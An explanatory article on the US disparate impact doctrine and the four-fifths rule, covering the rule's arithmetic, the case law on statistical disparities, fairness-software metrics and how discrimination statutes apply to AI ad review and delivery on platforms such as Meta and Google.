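# Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule as a pass-fail test for AI advertising systems

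## What are disparate impact and the four-fifths rule, and what do ad platforms decide?

Disparate impact is a theory of liability in United States discrimination law. It holds that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others and has no adequate justification. A protected group is people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a given law forbids discrimination. The four-fifths rule is a 1978 guideline that federal agencies use to spot possible disparate impact in hiring. They calculate the share of candidates an employer selects from each group, and treat a share below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. Researchers and regulators have since applied both ideas to automated systems. Advertising platforms are a natural candidate because companies such as Meta and Google use AI to decide which ads may run and who sees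 them.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer refuses to interview women. Disparate impact does not require intent. The US Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination.

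Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965, the company openly kept Black workers in one of the plant's five departments, Labor, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four. It then dropped the explicit restriction, but Black labourers now needed a high school diploma to transfer. New recruits to any department except Labor needed a diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. A few months later, the company let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The required scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them.

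Neither requirement mentioned race, and the Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose behind them. The Supreme Court did not dispute that finding but still ruled against the company. It cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The company could not show that either requirement was related to the work. It had adopted both without meaningful study, and white employees hired before the diploma requirement had continued to perform satisfactorily and earn promotions.

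The Court therefore held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer must be able to show that such a practice relates to job performance. It also held that Congress had not ordered employers to prefer less qualified candidates because of their minority origins, and that a test stays lawful if it fairly measures ability to do the job, even if groups score differently on it.

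The ruling thus combined two findings, a gap between groups and the lack of a good reason for it. The Court did not specify how large the gap had to be. It wrote only that the requirements disqualified Black candidates at a "substantially higher rate", and it had little need to be more exact when the gap was as large as 34 against 12.

### The rule and its arithmetic

Agencies that had to screen thousands of employers needed something more exact. In 1978 four of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Justice and Labor Departments, jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). That opinion does not bind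 employers, as the law firm Hinckley Allen notes in *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* (2026).

The four-fifths rule is in section 1607.4(D) of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. If the selection rate for "any race, sex, or ethnic group" is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal enforcement agencies will generally regard this as "evidence of adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). Adverse impact is the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. A rate above four-fifths will generally not count as such evidence. The section then gives exceptions to both parts of the rule.

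In symbols, for a group *g*:

selection rate of *g* = candidates selected from *g* ÷ candidates from *g*

impact ratio of *g* = selection rate of *g* ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The agencies take an impact ratio below 0.80 as a warning.

Suppose a warehouse gives every applicant a lifting test and hires everyone who passes. Of 120 men who apply, 60 pass, a selection rate of 50%. Of 80 women, 28 pass, a rate of 35%. The women's impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, which is below four-fifths (0.80) and therefore a warning under the rule. If four more women had passed, their rate would have been 40% and their ratio exactly 0.80, which would not trigger a warning. The rule compares selection rates, not the number of people hired from each group.

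With more than two groups, each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, even if the highest group is a small minority of the applicants. If four ethnic groups have selection rates of 50%, 46%, 42% and 38%, their impact ratios are 1.00, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.76, and only the last group falls below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

The figures in *Griggs* yield ratios far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The census rates for high school completion give 12 ÷ 34, or about 0.35, and the test results give 6 ÷ 58, or about 0.10. These are rough proxies, since the census counted men across the whole state rather than the people who applied to Duke Power.

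An employer can usually do this calculation from its own records, because the Guidelines require it to track how its selection procedures affect people by sex and by listed racial and ethnic groups. The agencies look first at the hiring process as a whole. If it shows no adverse impact, they usually take no action over individual stages. If it does, they expect the employer to examine each stage.

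A low ratio does not settle a lawsuit. Title VII cases follow an order of proof that lawyers call burden-shifting, which the Office of Legal Counsel sets out from the statute as Congress amended it in 1991:

1. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
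3. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The four-fifths ratio addresses only part of the first step, because it measures the size of a gap and not its cause. Duke Power lost because it could not show what the second step now requires.

### Ad enforcement

An ad platform makes two kinds of decisions that could treat groups unequally. Ad enforcement is the decision to approve, reject, label or restrict a submitted ad under the platform's advertising policies. Ad delivery is the automated choice of which eligible users see an approved ad.

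Meta starts reviewing an ad when the advertiser places an order, before the ad runs, and typically finishes within 24 hours, according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. It mainly uses automated tools, with human reviewers in some instances. The review may cover the ad's images, video, text and targeting, as well as the web page it links to. If the system finds a violation, Meta rejects the ad and may also restrict the advertiser's account. The advertiser can edit the ad, which Meta then treats as new, or request another review if the rejection seems mistaken. Meta can also review an ad again at any time and reject it while it is running.

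Some of the policies are simple to apply, such as the ban on profanity. Others require judgement. Meta forbids ads that assert or imply anything about a person's race, religion, sexual orientation or health, among other attributes. A clinic may advertise treatment for depression, but the ad may not imply that its readers are depressed, and a human or automated reviewer has to decide whether it does. The reviewer may mistakenly reject an ad that complies with the policy or approve one that violates it.

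Software does most of this work because there are so many ads. According to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in the year, restricted a further 4.8 billion, and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. The report sorts the ads by policy, with about 1.29 billion under abuse of the ad network, 354 million under dating and companionship, and 88 million under healthcare and medicines. An audit across protected groups would need them sorted differently, such as by who placed the ad or whom it concerned.

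Language models now do a growing share of ad review. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026) describes models designed to infer the intent behind an ad, whereas earlier systems matched keywords. The models use signals such as account age and campaign patterns, so the result can depend on the advertiser's history as well as the ad. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most Responsive Search Ads, a common text format, on submission and using human experts for complex cases. Meta is making a similar shift. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would cut back on contractors who moderate posts. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that by June Meta was sending more of its human review requests, for ads and other content, to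 language models, and that most were due to move by the end of the year.

Both companies report that accuracy has improved. Google says it cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025, but gives neither the starting number nor a matching figure for rejected ads. Meta's figures cover content moderation in general. In a reply quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said that in its latest tests, AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Meta was responding to employees who had complained that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Both accounts can be true, because average accuracy can improve while the remaining mistakes fall mostly on speakers of one language or members of one group. An overall error rate cannot show whether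 this is happening.

Outsiders mostly learn of mistakes when the victim is prominent. In the autumn of 2026, the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida all ran into restrictions on Meta's platforms. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. We can't learn much from three cases about how often such errors happen or whom they affect.

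### Ad delivery

An approved ad still has to win its place on someone's screen. The advertiser first chooses an audience, for instance by age, location or interests, though for ads about credit, employment or housing Meta limits the categories on offer. Whenever a place opens up for a particular user, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose chosen audience includes that user. Instagram, which Meta owns, lists three ingredients in each ad's score: the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate (how likely this user is to click, buy or do whatever else the advertiser wants) and the quality of the ad. Machine learning models supply the last two. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

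total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The ad with the highest total value wins. Advertisers often set a budget rather than a bid and let Meta bid for each user on their behalf. Other platforms differ in detail; Google's display auction, for example, ranks ads on bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to *About the Display Network ad auction*.

In an invented example, a haulage firm bids $2.00 per click for a job ad and a shop bids $1.00 per click for a shoe ad. Both ads have a quality score of 0.01, and both advertisers have included Anna and Ben in their audiences.

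| User | Ad | Bid | Estimated action rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Job | $2.00 | 1% | 0.03 |
| Anna | Shoes | $1.00 | 4% | 0.05 |
| Ben | Job | $2.00 | 3% | 0.07 |
| Ben | Shoes | $1.00 | 4% | 0.05 |

Anna sees the shoe ad, even though the haulage firm bid twice as much, and Ben sees the job ad. The firm wanted to reach both and bid the same for each. Only the model's estimate of how each would respond differs. If those estimates run lower for women than for men across a large audience, the job ad will reach mostly men, even though nobody at the firm chose that. The models also keep learning from the responses each ad draws, so early results affect later estimates.

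The two decisions are less separate than this account suggests. Meta warns that a low-quality ad may perform worse even if it breaks no policy, and an advertiser whose ad hardly anyone sees may not care much which decision was responsible.

### Audits and the appeal of a pass mark

In an external audit, someone outside the company that runs a system compares the system's behaviour with a stated standard and reports the result. Auditors differ greatly in what they can see. Under a 2022 settlement between Meta and the Justice Department over housing ads, a consulting firm called Guidehouse receives aggregate figures from Meta every four months, recalculates the agreed measure and compares it with agreed targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, subject to the department's consent. Guidehouse runs no test ads, so, as Imana and colleagues point out, it has little means of checking whether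 the figures are accurate. Imana and colleagues instead bought ads through the tools open to any advertiser and studied how Meta delivered them. This kind of "black-box" audit needs no privileged access to the company's data, but it covers only the ads that the auditor can afford to run.

A single ratio appeals to either sort of auditor. Calculating it requires only the number of candidates in each group and the number who succeeded, not access to the model that made the decisions. A regulator can announce the cut-off in advance, and a company can test itself against it before anyone else does. The full legal inquiry into causes, justifications and alternatives takes lawyers, experts and much time, and few agencies could conduct one for every automated system in use. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) observe in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that regulators with limited resources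 already use the rule as a shortcut outside the courtroom.

Their paper mainly criticises what engineers then did with the shortcut. Popular software for testing AI systems includes a metric called "disparate impact", which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by the majority group's rate and flags a result of 0.8 or lower. The metric is named after the legal doctrine but leaves out most of it, including the choice of a proper comparison population, the test of statistical significance and the employer's chance to justify the practice. It also departs from the 1978 rule, which compares each group with the most successful group rather than the largest. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance from the commission that enforces Title VII, covers how to assess adverse impact in hiring tools that use AI.

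Those tools select people for jobs, as the agencies had in mind in 1978. An ad platform approves or rejects ads, then distributes them among people who did not apply for anything. For each decision, an auditor could divide one group's rate by another's and compare the result with 0.80. The question is whether an auditor can pass or fail such a system using one ratio and one cut-off.

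## What does failing the four-fifths rule prove in court?

Failing the four-fifths rule does not prove unlawful discrimination in court. It is relevant to only the first of the three steps in a Title VII case, and a judge may prefer other evidence even at that step.

### A screen for investigators

In a 2024 version of their paper, Watkins and colleagues trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the choice of 80%. According to one account of the drafting, some of the people involved wanted 70% and others wanted 90%, so they settled on the midpoint. They also wanted a statistical test but did not think the state's enforcement staff could run one. In 1978, when the federal EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year by one estimate, its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke of the need to decide which to pursue first.

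In EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, issued in 1979 to explain the Guidelines, the federal agencies call the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" that is "not intended as a legal definition". They say the Guidelines do not tolerate discrimination of up to 20%, because unlawful discrimination may exist whatever the difference in selection rates. They also say that a low ratio supports only an initial inference and a request for more information.

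### The exceptions

Under the regulation, the agencies can depart from the rule in both directions. They may find adverse impact at a ratio above 0.80 if the difference is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying (EEOC). They may find no adverse impact at a ratio below 0.80 if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large, and practically significant when it is large enough to matter.

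The EEOC and its partner agencies give the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record. They suppose that national figures show this would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. This finding relies on comparing the groups' rejection rates instead of their selection rates.

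The agencies' examples of low ratios involve small employers. One hires three of 20 men and one of ten women, which gives rates of 15% and 10% and a ratio of 0.67. The agencies would not act on four hires. Another hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher. In such cases, the agencies advise checking whether the lower rate persists over a longer period.

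The agencies that issued the rule didn't start with a significance test because, when an employer hires few people, even a large and real difference between groups will often fail one, and the employer would escape scrutiny. The four-fifths ratio, by contrast, can flag a difference that rests on a handful of hires. The rule's exceptions call for a significance test where the ratio is least reliable.

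### How courts test a disparity

Judges have mostly preferred the significance test. The Supreme Court set the pattern in two 1977 cases, neither about disparate impact. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years, 339 of the 870 people the county summoned were Mexican American. A random draw would have produced about 688. The Court measured the shortfall in standard deviations, which describe how far a count typically strays from its expected value by chance. One standard deviation was about 12 people, so the county was about 29 standard deviations short. The Court wrote that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

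*Hazelwood School District v. United States* applied the same measure to a school district outside St Louis, where 15 of the 405 teachers hired over two years were Black. If the comparison included teachers from the city, 15.4% of the available teachers were Black, and the number of Black teachers hired was more than six standard deviations below the expected number. Without the city, the figure was 5.7% and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a finding on which pool was right.

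Most federal courts have since settled on a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, according to *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a ruling by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. If two groups had the same chances, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time.

The calculation is short. Take the warehouse that hired 60 of 120 men and 28 of 80 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. Overall it hired 88 of 200 applicants, or 44%. If *p* is that overall rate and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two groups, then:

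standard deviation of the gap = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*) )

= √( 0.44 × 0.56 × (1/120 + 1/80) ) ≈ 0.072

The gap between 50% and 35% is 15 percentage points, or about 2.1 standard deviations, which is just enough for a court using the usual threshold to find a significant disparity. If half as many people had applied and the rates had been the same, the gap would have been only 1.5 standard deviations, and the court would not have found one. The ratio is 0.70 in both cases, so both fail the four-fifths rule.

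The formula is an approximation that becomes inaccurate when numbers are very small. Experts then often use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly. In the agencies' example of four hires from 20 men and ten women, there are 27,405 ways to choose four people from the 30, and 16,245 of them include one woman or none. An employer choosing at random would therefore hire that few women 59% of the time. Courts accept Fisher's test and the similar chi-squared test, but as Watkins and colleagues note, the two occasionally give conflicting results, and the judge then has to choose between them based on the facts of the case.

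### Does the gap also have to be large?

The two approaches conflicted in *Jones v. City of Boston*. Starting in 1999, Boston's police department tested the hair of its officers and cadets for drugs every year. Most of the ten plaintiffs had lost their jobs after testing positive for cocaine. They denied using it and argued that the test produced false positives on types of hair common among Black people. The department's experts disputed that claim.

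The figures below come from the ruling, except the two ratios, which are calculated from them. The impact ratio compares the groups' pass rates. The rejection ratio divides one group's failure rate by the lowest group failure rate.

| Period | Black officers and cadets: positive / tested | White officers and cadets: positive / tested | Impact ratio | Rejection ratio | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
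| 2000 | 4 / 537 | 3 / 1,467 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| 2002 | 15 / 532 | 4 / 1,375 | 0.97 | 9.7 | 4.41 |
| 2003 | 6 / 529 | 3 / 1,260 | 0.99 | 4.8 | 2.01 |
| 1999–2006 | 55 / 4,222 | 30 / 10,835 | 0.99 | 4.7 | 7.14 |

The trial judge compared passing rates and ruled for the department. Black employees passed at a rate at least 97% of the white rate, according to two lawyers who wrote about the decision (Califano and Kappelman, 2012). The judge refused to compare failure rates, saying that the EEOC's rule concerns "'selection' rates rather than 'exclusion' rates".

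The First Circuit overturned the ruling. If the 85 positive results had been distributed at random, about 24 would have come from Black officers and cadets. Instead, 55 did, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. The department replied that a disparity should also be practically significant, and proposed the four-fifths rule as the measure.

The judges took this argument seriously. They accepted that a big enough sample makes almost any difference statistically significant, and gave the example of a coin that lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips. They also thought that the EEOC's guidelines implied a test of the disparity's size, that a tiny disparity is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and that trying to remove a tiny disparity may backfire. But they knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance, so a judge would have to decide by feel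 whether a disparity was large enough to sue over.

The four-fifths rule could not fill that gap. The court imagined a police department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 of the Black officers and none of the white ones. The department satisfies the rule because 82% of Black officers keep their jobs, against 100% of white officers. If firing is treated as the "selection" instead, a single dismissal would break the rule. If the same department gave a raise to 12 white officers (1%) and three Black officers (0.6%), the ratio would be 0.60 and the department would fail, though the policy would affect far fewer people and do them much less harm.

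Other appeals courts have given weight to the size of the difference. In 1991 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, found no disparate impact where the difference was statistically significant but small. In 1993 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, dismissed a 4.5-point difference in selection rates as trivial. The First Circuit called the case law "sparse and divided". A company could therefore win this stage of a case in one part of the country and lose it in another with the same records.

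The First Circuit decided it didn't need a test of how large a disparity is, partly because the plaintiff still has more to prove. The smaller the disparity, the harder it is to show that another practice would reduce it.

### From a disparity to a ruling

Much of the modern order of proof comes from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaska salmon cannery. Most of the company's cannery workers were nonwhite, while most of its other workers were white. The Supreme Court disagreed with an appeals court that had thought this contrast was enough to make the company justify itself. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the justices feared that employers facing such claims would turn to racial quotas. The Court required plaintiffs to identify the specific employment practice responsible and show that it had caused the disparity.

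The justices also required the employer only to produce some evidence of a business reason, leaving the plaintiff to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and an employer must now prove its justification. Congress kept the requirement that the plaintiff identify a specific practice, with one exception. The court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements are inseparable for analysis. Plaintiffs might invoke that exception against a machine learning model that combines hundreds of signals into a single score.

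A woman who sues the warehouse must show that the lifting test caused the gap. The small number of women who work there is not enough to make her case. The warehouse must then prove that the test measures lifting that the job actually involves and that its use is consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, she can still win by proving that an alternative, perhaps a lighter test combined with a hoist, would serve the warehouse equally well and exclude fewer women, and that the warehouse refuses to adopt it. The First Circuit added that a plaintiff who relies on a large sample to show a small disparity must generally show with equal confidence that the alternative would do better.

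The Boston officers' victory in 2014 covered only the first of these stages. The First Circuit found a disparate impact and sent the case back for the trial court to consider the other two. The case returned to the First Circuit in 2016, 11 years after the lawsuit began.

A low impact ratio can also matter in a case about intent. The law firm Ogletree says a pronounced disparity the employer cannot explain may serve as circumstantial evidence of disparate treatment.

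### Why an employer cannot simply correct the number

An employer that changes an outcome because of a low impact ratio can be sued for doing so and lose. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion, and on one of them 64% of white candidates passed, against 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

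The Court held that discarding the results because of the race of those who had passed was disparate treatment. The city could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. Both sides agreed that the exams had a disparate impact, but the Court called that only "a threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity". The exams were job related, and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative that it had refused to use. A ratio far below four-fifths was therefore not enough to make the exams unlawful or to justify discarding the results.

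Employers have more freedom before they know who has passed. The Court said that they may consider how to design a test so that it gives people of every race a fair opportunity. But under another provision of the 1991 Act, they may not adjust employment test scores or set different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the four-fifths rule as a pass mark, because the quickest way to raise a failing ratio is to be more lenient with members of the group that does worse, which these rules restrict.

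### How the rule became a "disparate impact metric"

The "disparate impact" metric in fairness software goes back to *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues. Their definition applies to a data set that records a yes-or-no decision about each person and whether that person belongs to the majority group. The data set "has disparate impact" if:

P(yes | minority) ÷ P(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

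Each P is the share of that group that gets a yes. The paper also proposed a way to alter the data so that a model trained on it could not easily tell the groups apart.

Watkins and colleagues reconstruct how one gets from the 1978 regulation to this formula by changing a few words at a time:

| The 1978 rule | The metric |
|---|---|
| Agencies will generally regard a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio is disparate impact |
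| The decision is an employment selection | The decision can be any with a favourable and an unfavourable outcome |
| Each race, sex or ethnic group has its own ratio | There are only two groups |
| The comparison is with the group that has the highest rate | The comparison is with the majority |

The first change is the most harmful, but the last can reverse the result. If a lender approves 60% of minority applicants and 40% of majority applicants, the metric is 1.5, well above the 0.8 threshold, so the disparity isn't flagged. Under the 1978 method, the majority's impact ratio is 0.67, so it is flagged. Some software catches such cases by flagging any ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25.

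Some of the software built on the metric treated 0.80 as a pass mark. Audit-AI, from the hiring company pymetrics, described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although the agencies had denied this in 1979. Users had downloaded another tool, Aequitas, more than 80,000 times by February 2022. It applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures too, including false positive rates, and its sample report said that a system within the range would pass the audit. Microsoft's Fairlearn had no suggested threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and, finding none, had taken 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

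Their 2022 paper goes too far in calling the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. Comparing selection rates can help establish a disparity, and the Supreme Court cited such rates in *Ricci*. Their objection to naming the metric "disparate impact" is much stronger, since a user who sees "disparate impact: none" may reasonably take that as a legal conclusion. But a regulator could avoid that confusion by openly adopting 0.80 as its own standard, without claiming that it settles what the law requires.

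### The case for a bright line

Besides being inexpensive and predictable, such a standard would deal with a problem that significance tests create for automated systems. Suppose a system makes five million decisions about each of two groups and approves 50.0% of one and 49.9% of the other. The gap is more than three standard deviations, so a court could rule out chance with some confidence, but the impact ratio is 0.998 and hardly anyone would call the gap unfair. The First Circuit could rely on the later stages of a lawsuit to weed out trivial disparities. An audit that only produces a number has no later stages, so almost every very large system would fail if the audit relied on significance alone.

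The four-fifths rule is less predictable than promised, because a fair procedure can fail it by chance. If an employer gives each of 50 men and 50 women the same 20% chance of a job, luck alone will leave one sex with an impact ratio below 0.80 in about 56% of hiring rounds. The employer therefore cannot know in advance whether an even-handed procedure will meet the cut-off. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, such a procedure will almost never fail. A workable standard would need a minimum sample, and that minimum rises as the favourable outcome becomes rarer, so ads that few people click would need a larger one.

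The cut-off also doesn't reliably separate trivial disparities from serious ones. It rightly ignores the gap between 50.0% and 49.9%, but it would also have cleared Boston's hair test, which had a ratio of 0.99, and the department that fired 90 Black officers. A regulator could fix this by adding a second limit, on the ratio of rejection rates. But the regulator would have to choose a number for that limit too, and small counts cause even more trouble with rejections, since one positive test against none produces an infinite ratio.

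New York City requires some employers to publish impact ratios but sets no pass mark. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must examine the tool within the year before the employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations go beyond the federal Guidelines, under which the EEOC does not expect employers to routinely compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. For tools that produce a score instead of a decision, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

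The city took its formula from the Guidelines but left out the 0.80 threshold. No ratio counts as a failure, and the law does not require an employer to act on a low one. This avoids presenting an arbitrary cut-off as a legal verdict, but a job applicant who reads that a tool scored 0.74 has little idea what to conclude. The employer need not state in the summary whether chance could explain the figure or whether the tool predicts good work. A low ratio helps potential plaintiffs, and an employer can still be held liable if the ratio is high.

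Employers can also avoid publishing anything by deciding that the law does not apply to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not cover them.

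## Which laws reach ad platforms, and does the rule still stand?

New York wrote its audit law for employers, as federal agencies had done with the Guidelines. No federal discrimination statute names ad platforms, so a claim against Meta or Google has to fit a law written for others, such as employers, landlords or banks. Whether it fits depends on what the ad offers and who is complaining.

### Jobs, housing and credit

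In the US, a plaintiff can bring a disparate-impact claim only under a statute that allows it. Four federal statutes matter most for advertising.

| Statute | Protected characteristics | Who must comply | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs) | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Employers, employment agencies, unions, training programmes | Yes, in the statute's text since 1991 |
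| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Age, from 40 upwards | Employers, employment agencies, unions | Yes, since a 2005 Supreme Court ruling |
| Fair Housing Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children in the household | Sellers, landlords, lenders and anyone who publishes a housing ad | Yes, since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance | Creditors | Regulators long accepted it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled |

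Title VII is hard to apply to ad platforms because the platform is not the employer. The Act also covers employment agencies, which it defines broadly as anyone who regularly undertakes to procure workers for an employer or jobs for workers. A company that chooses which users see a job ad arguably does this, but the question is unsettled. The advertiser is easier to sue, although it may not know that the platform showed its ad mostly to men.

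Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have also held that the age statute allows disparate impact claims by existing employees but not by outside applicants. A 55-year-old who never applied because they never saw the ad has an even weaker claim.

The Fair Housing Act reaches platforms most directly. It forbids anyone to make, print or publish a housing ad that indicates a preference based on a protected characteristic, so it covers the newspaper or website as well as the landlord. In the leading case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Act, with conditions. The Court wrote, in a passage the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, that liability "based solely on a showing of a statistical disparity" might raise serious constitutional questions. A ratio alone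 is therefore not enough. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and the defendant must have room to explain what valid interest the policy serves.

The credit statute applies to creditors, but its main regulation, Regulation B, extends part of its ban on discrimination to businesses that regularly refer would-be borrowers to creditors. These might include platforms that deliver loan ads. None of the four statutes covers ads for shoes, holidays or election candidates.

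These laws mainly protect people looking for work, a home or a loan, and an advertiser whose ads a platform rejects is usually seeking none of these. Its best federal claim may be under section 1981 of title 42, which gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. But the Supreme Court held in 1982 that section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, and in 2020 that the plaintiff must show the outcome would have been different if not for race. If Meta rejected the ads of Black-owned shops twice as often as those of white-owned shops, the owners could not win under section 1981 on that figure alone.

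### Party, viewpoint and topic

None of these statutes protects political party or viewpoint. The First Amendment does, but only against the government. If a platform approved 60% of one party's ads and 90% of the other's, the impact ratio would be 0.67, well below four-fifths, but the platform would not have broken any federal discrimination law. Disparate impact doctrine applies even less to an ad's topic, such as abortion or gun control, because the doctrine compares groups of people rather than groups of messages.

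Congress has regulated political advertising separately, and only in some media. A broadcast station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer rivals an equal opportunity, but this duty does not extend to social media. Most disputes over rejected political ads therefore fall outside disparate impact law, including those over the restrictions that the No Kings coalition and the Florida Senate candidate faced in 2026.

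A political advertiser could try to reframe its complaint around a protected group. For example, a voting rights organisation with mostly Black members might argue that a policy on "social issue" ads falls more heavily on Black advertisers. It would then need a statute that covers political ads and allows disparate-impact claims. Section 1981 might cover the ads, since buying an ad is a contract, but it does not allow disparate-impact claims.

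Some local laws go further. Seattle forbids discrimination based on political ideology, and Madison, Wisconsin, protects political beliefs. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act protects political affiliation in employment, housing and public accommodations (businesses that serve the public). It defines affiliation as belonging to or endorsing a political party, so a campaign against a pipeline would probably not qualify, but a party's local branch might. The Act also prohibits practices that have a discriminatory effect, so in principle a party in the District could bring a disparate impact claim over rejected ads. It would still have to overcome the platform's defences, which are strongest in disputes about political speech.

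### Section 230 and editorial freedom

Platforms usually begin their defence with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have applied this to decisions to take material down as well as to leave it up. In 2015, a federal judge in California used it to dismiss a discrimination claim by Sikhs for Justice, a human rights group whose page Facebook had blocked in India. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal. An advertiser suing over a rejected ad would face the same defence.

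The defence is weaker when the platform helped to create the unlawful content. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit considered Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly unlawful content, so Section 230 did not protect that part of the service. Roommates.com still won in 2012, because the court decided that the Fair Housing Act does not govern the choice of a flatmate.

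A second defence is the platform's freedom of speech. A 2021 Florida law restricted large platforms from removing political candidates, and a Texas law from the same year barred them from moderating users' posts by viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered the full range of activities the laws covered. But a majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of views.

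That reasoning gives platforms a strong defence of their ad enforcement. An advertising policy is a set of content standards, and a law requiring equal approval rates for Democratic and Republican ads would probably fail. Ad delivery is less clearly protected. The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behaviour, without regard to any content standard. Meta's estimated action rate, which predicts who will click, looks much more like one of those algorithms than like an editor's judgement.

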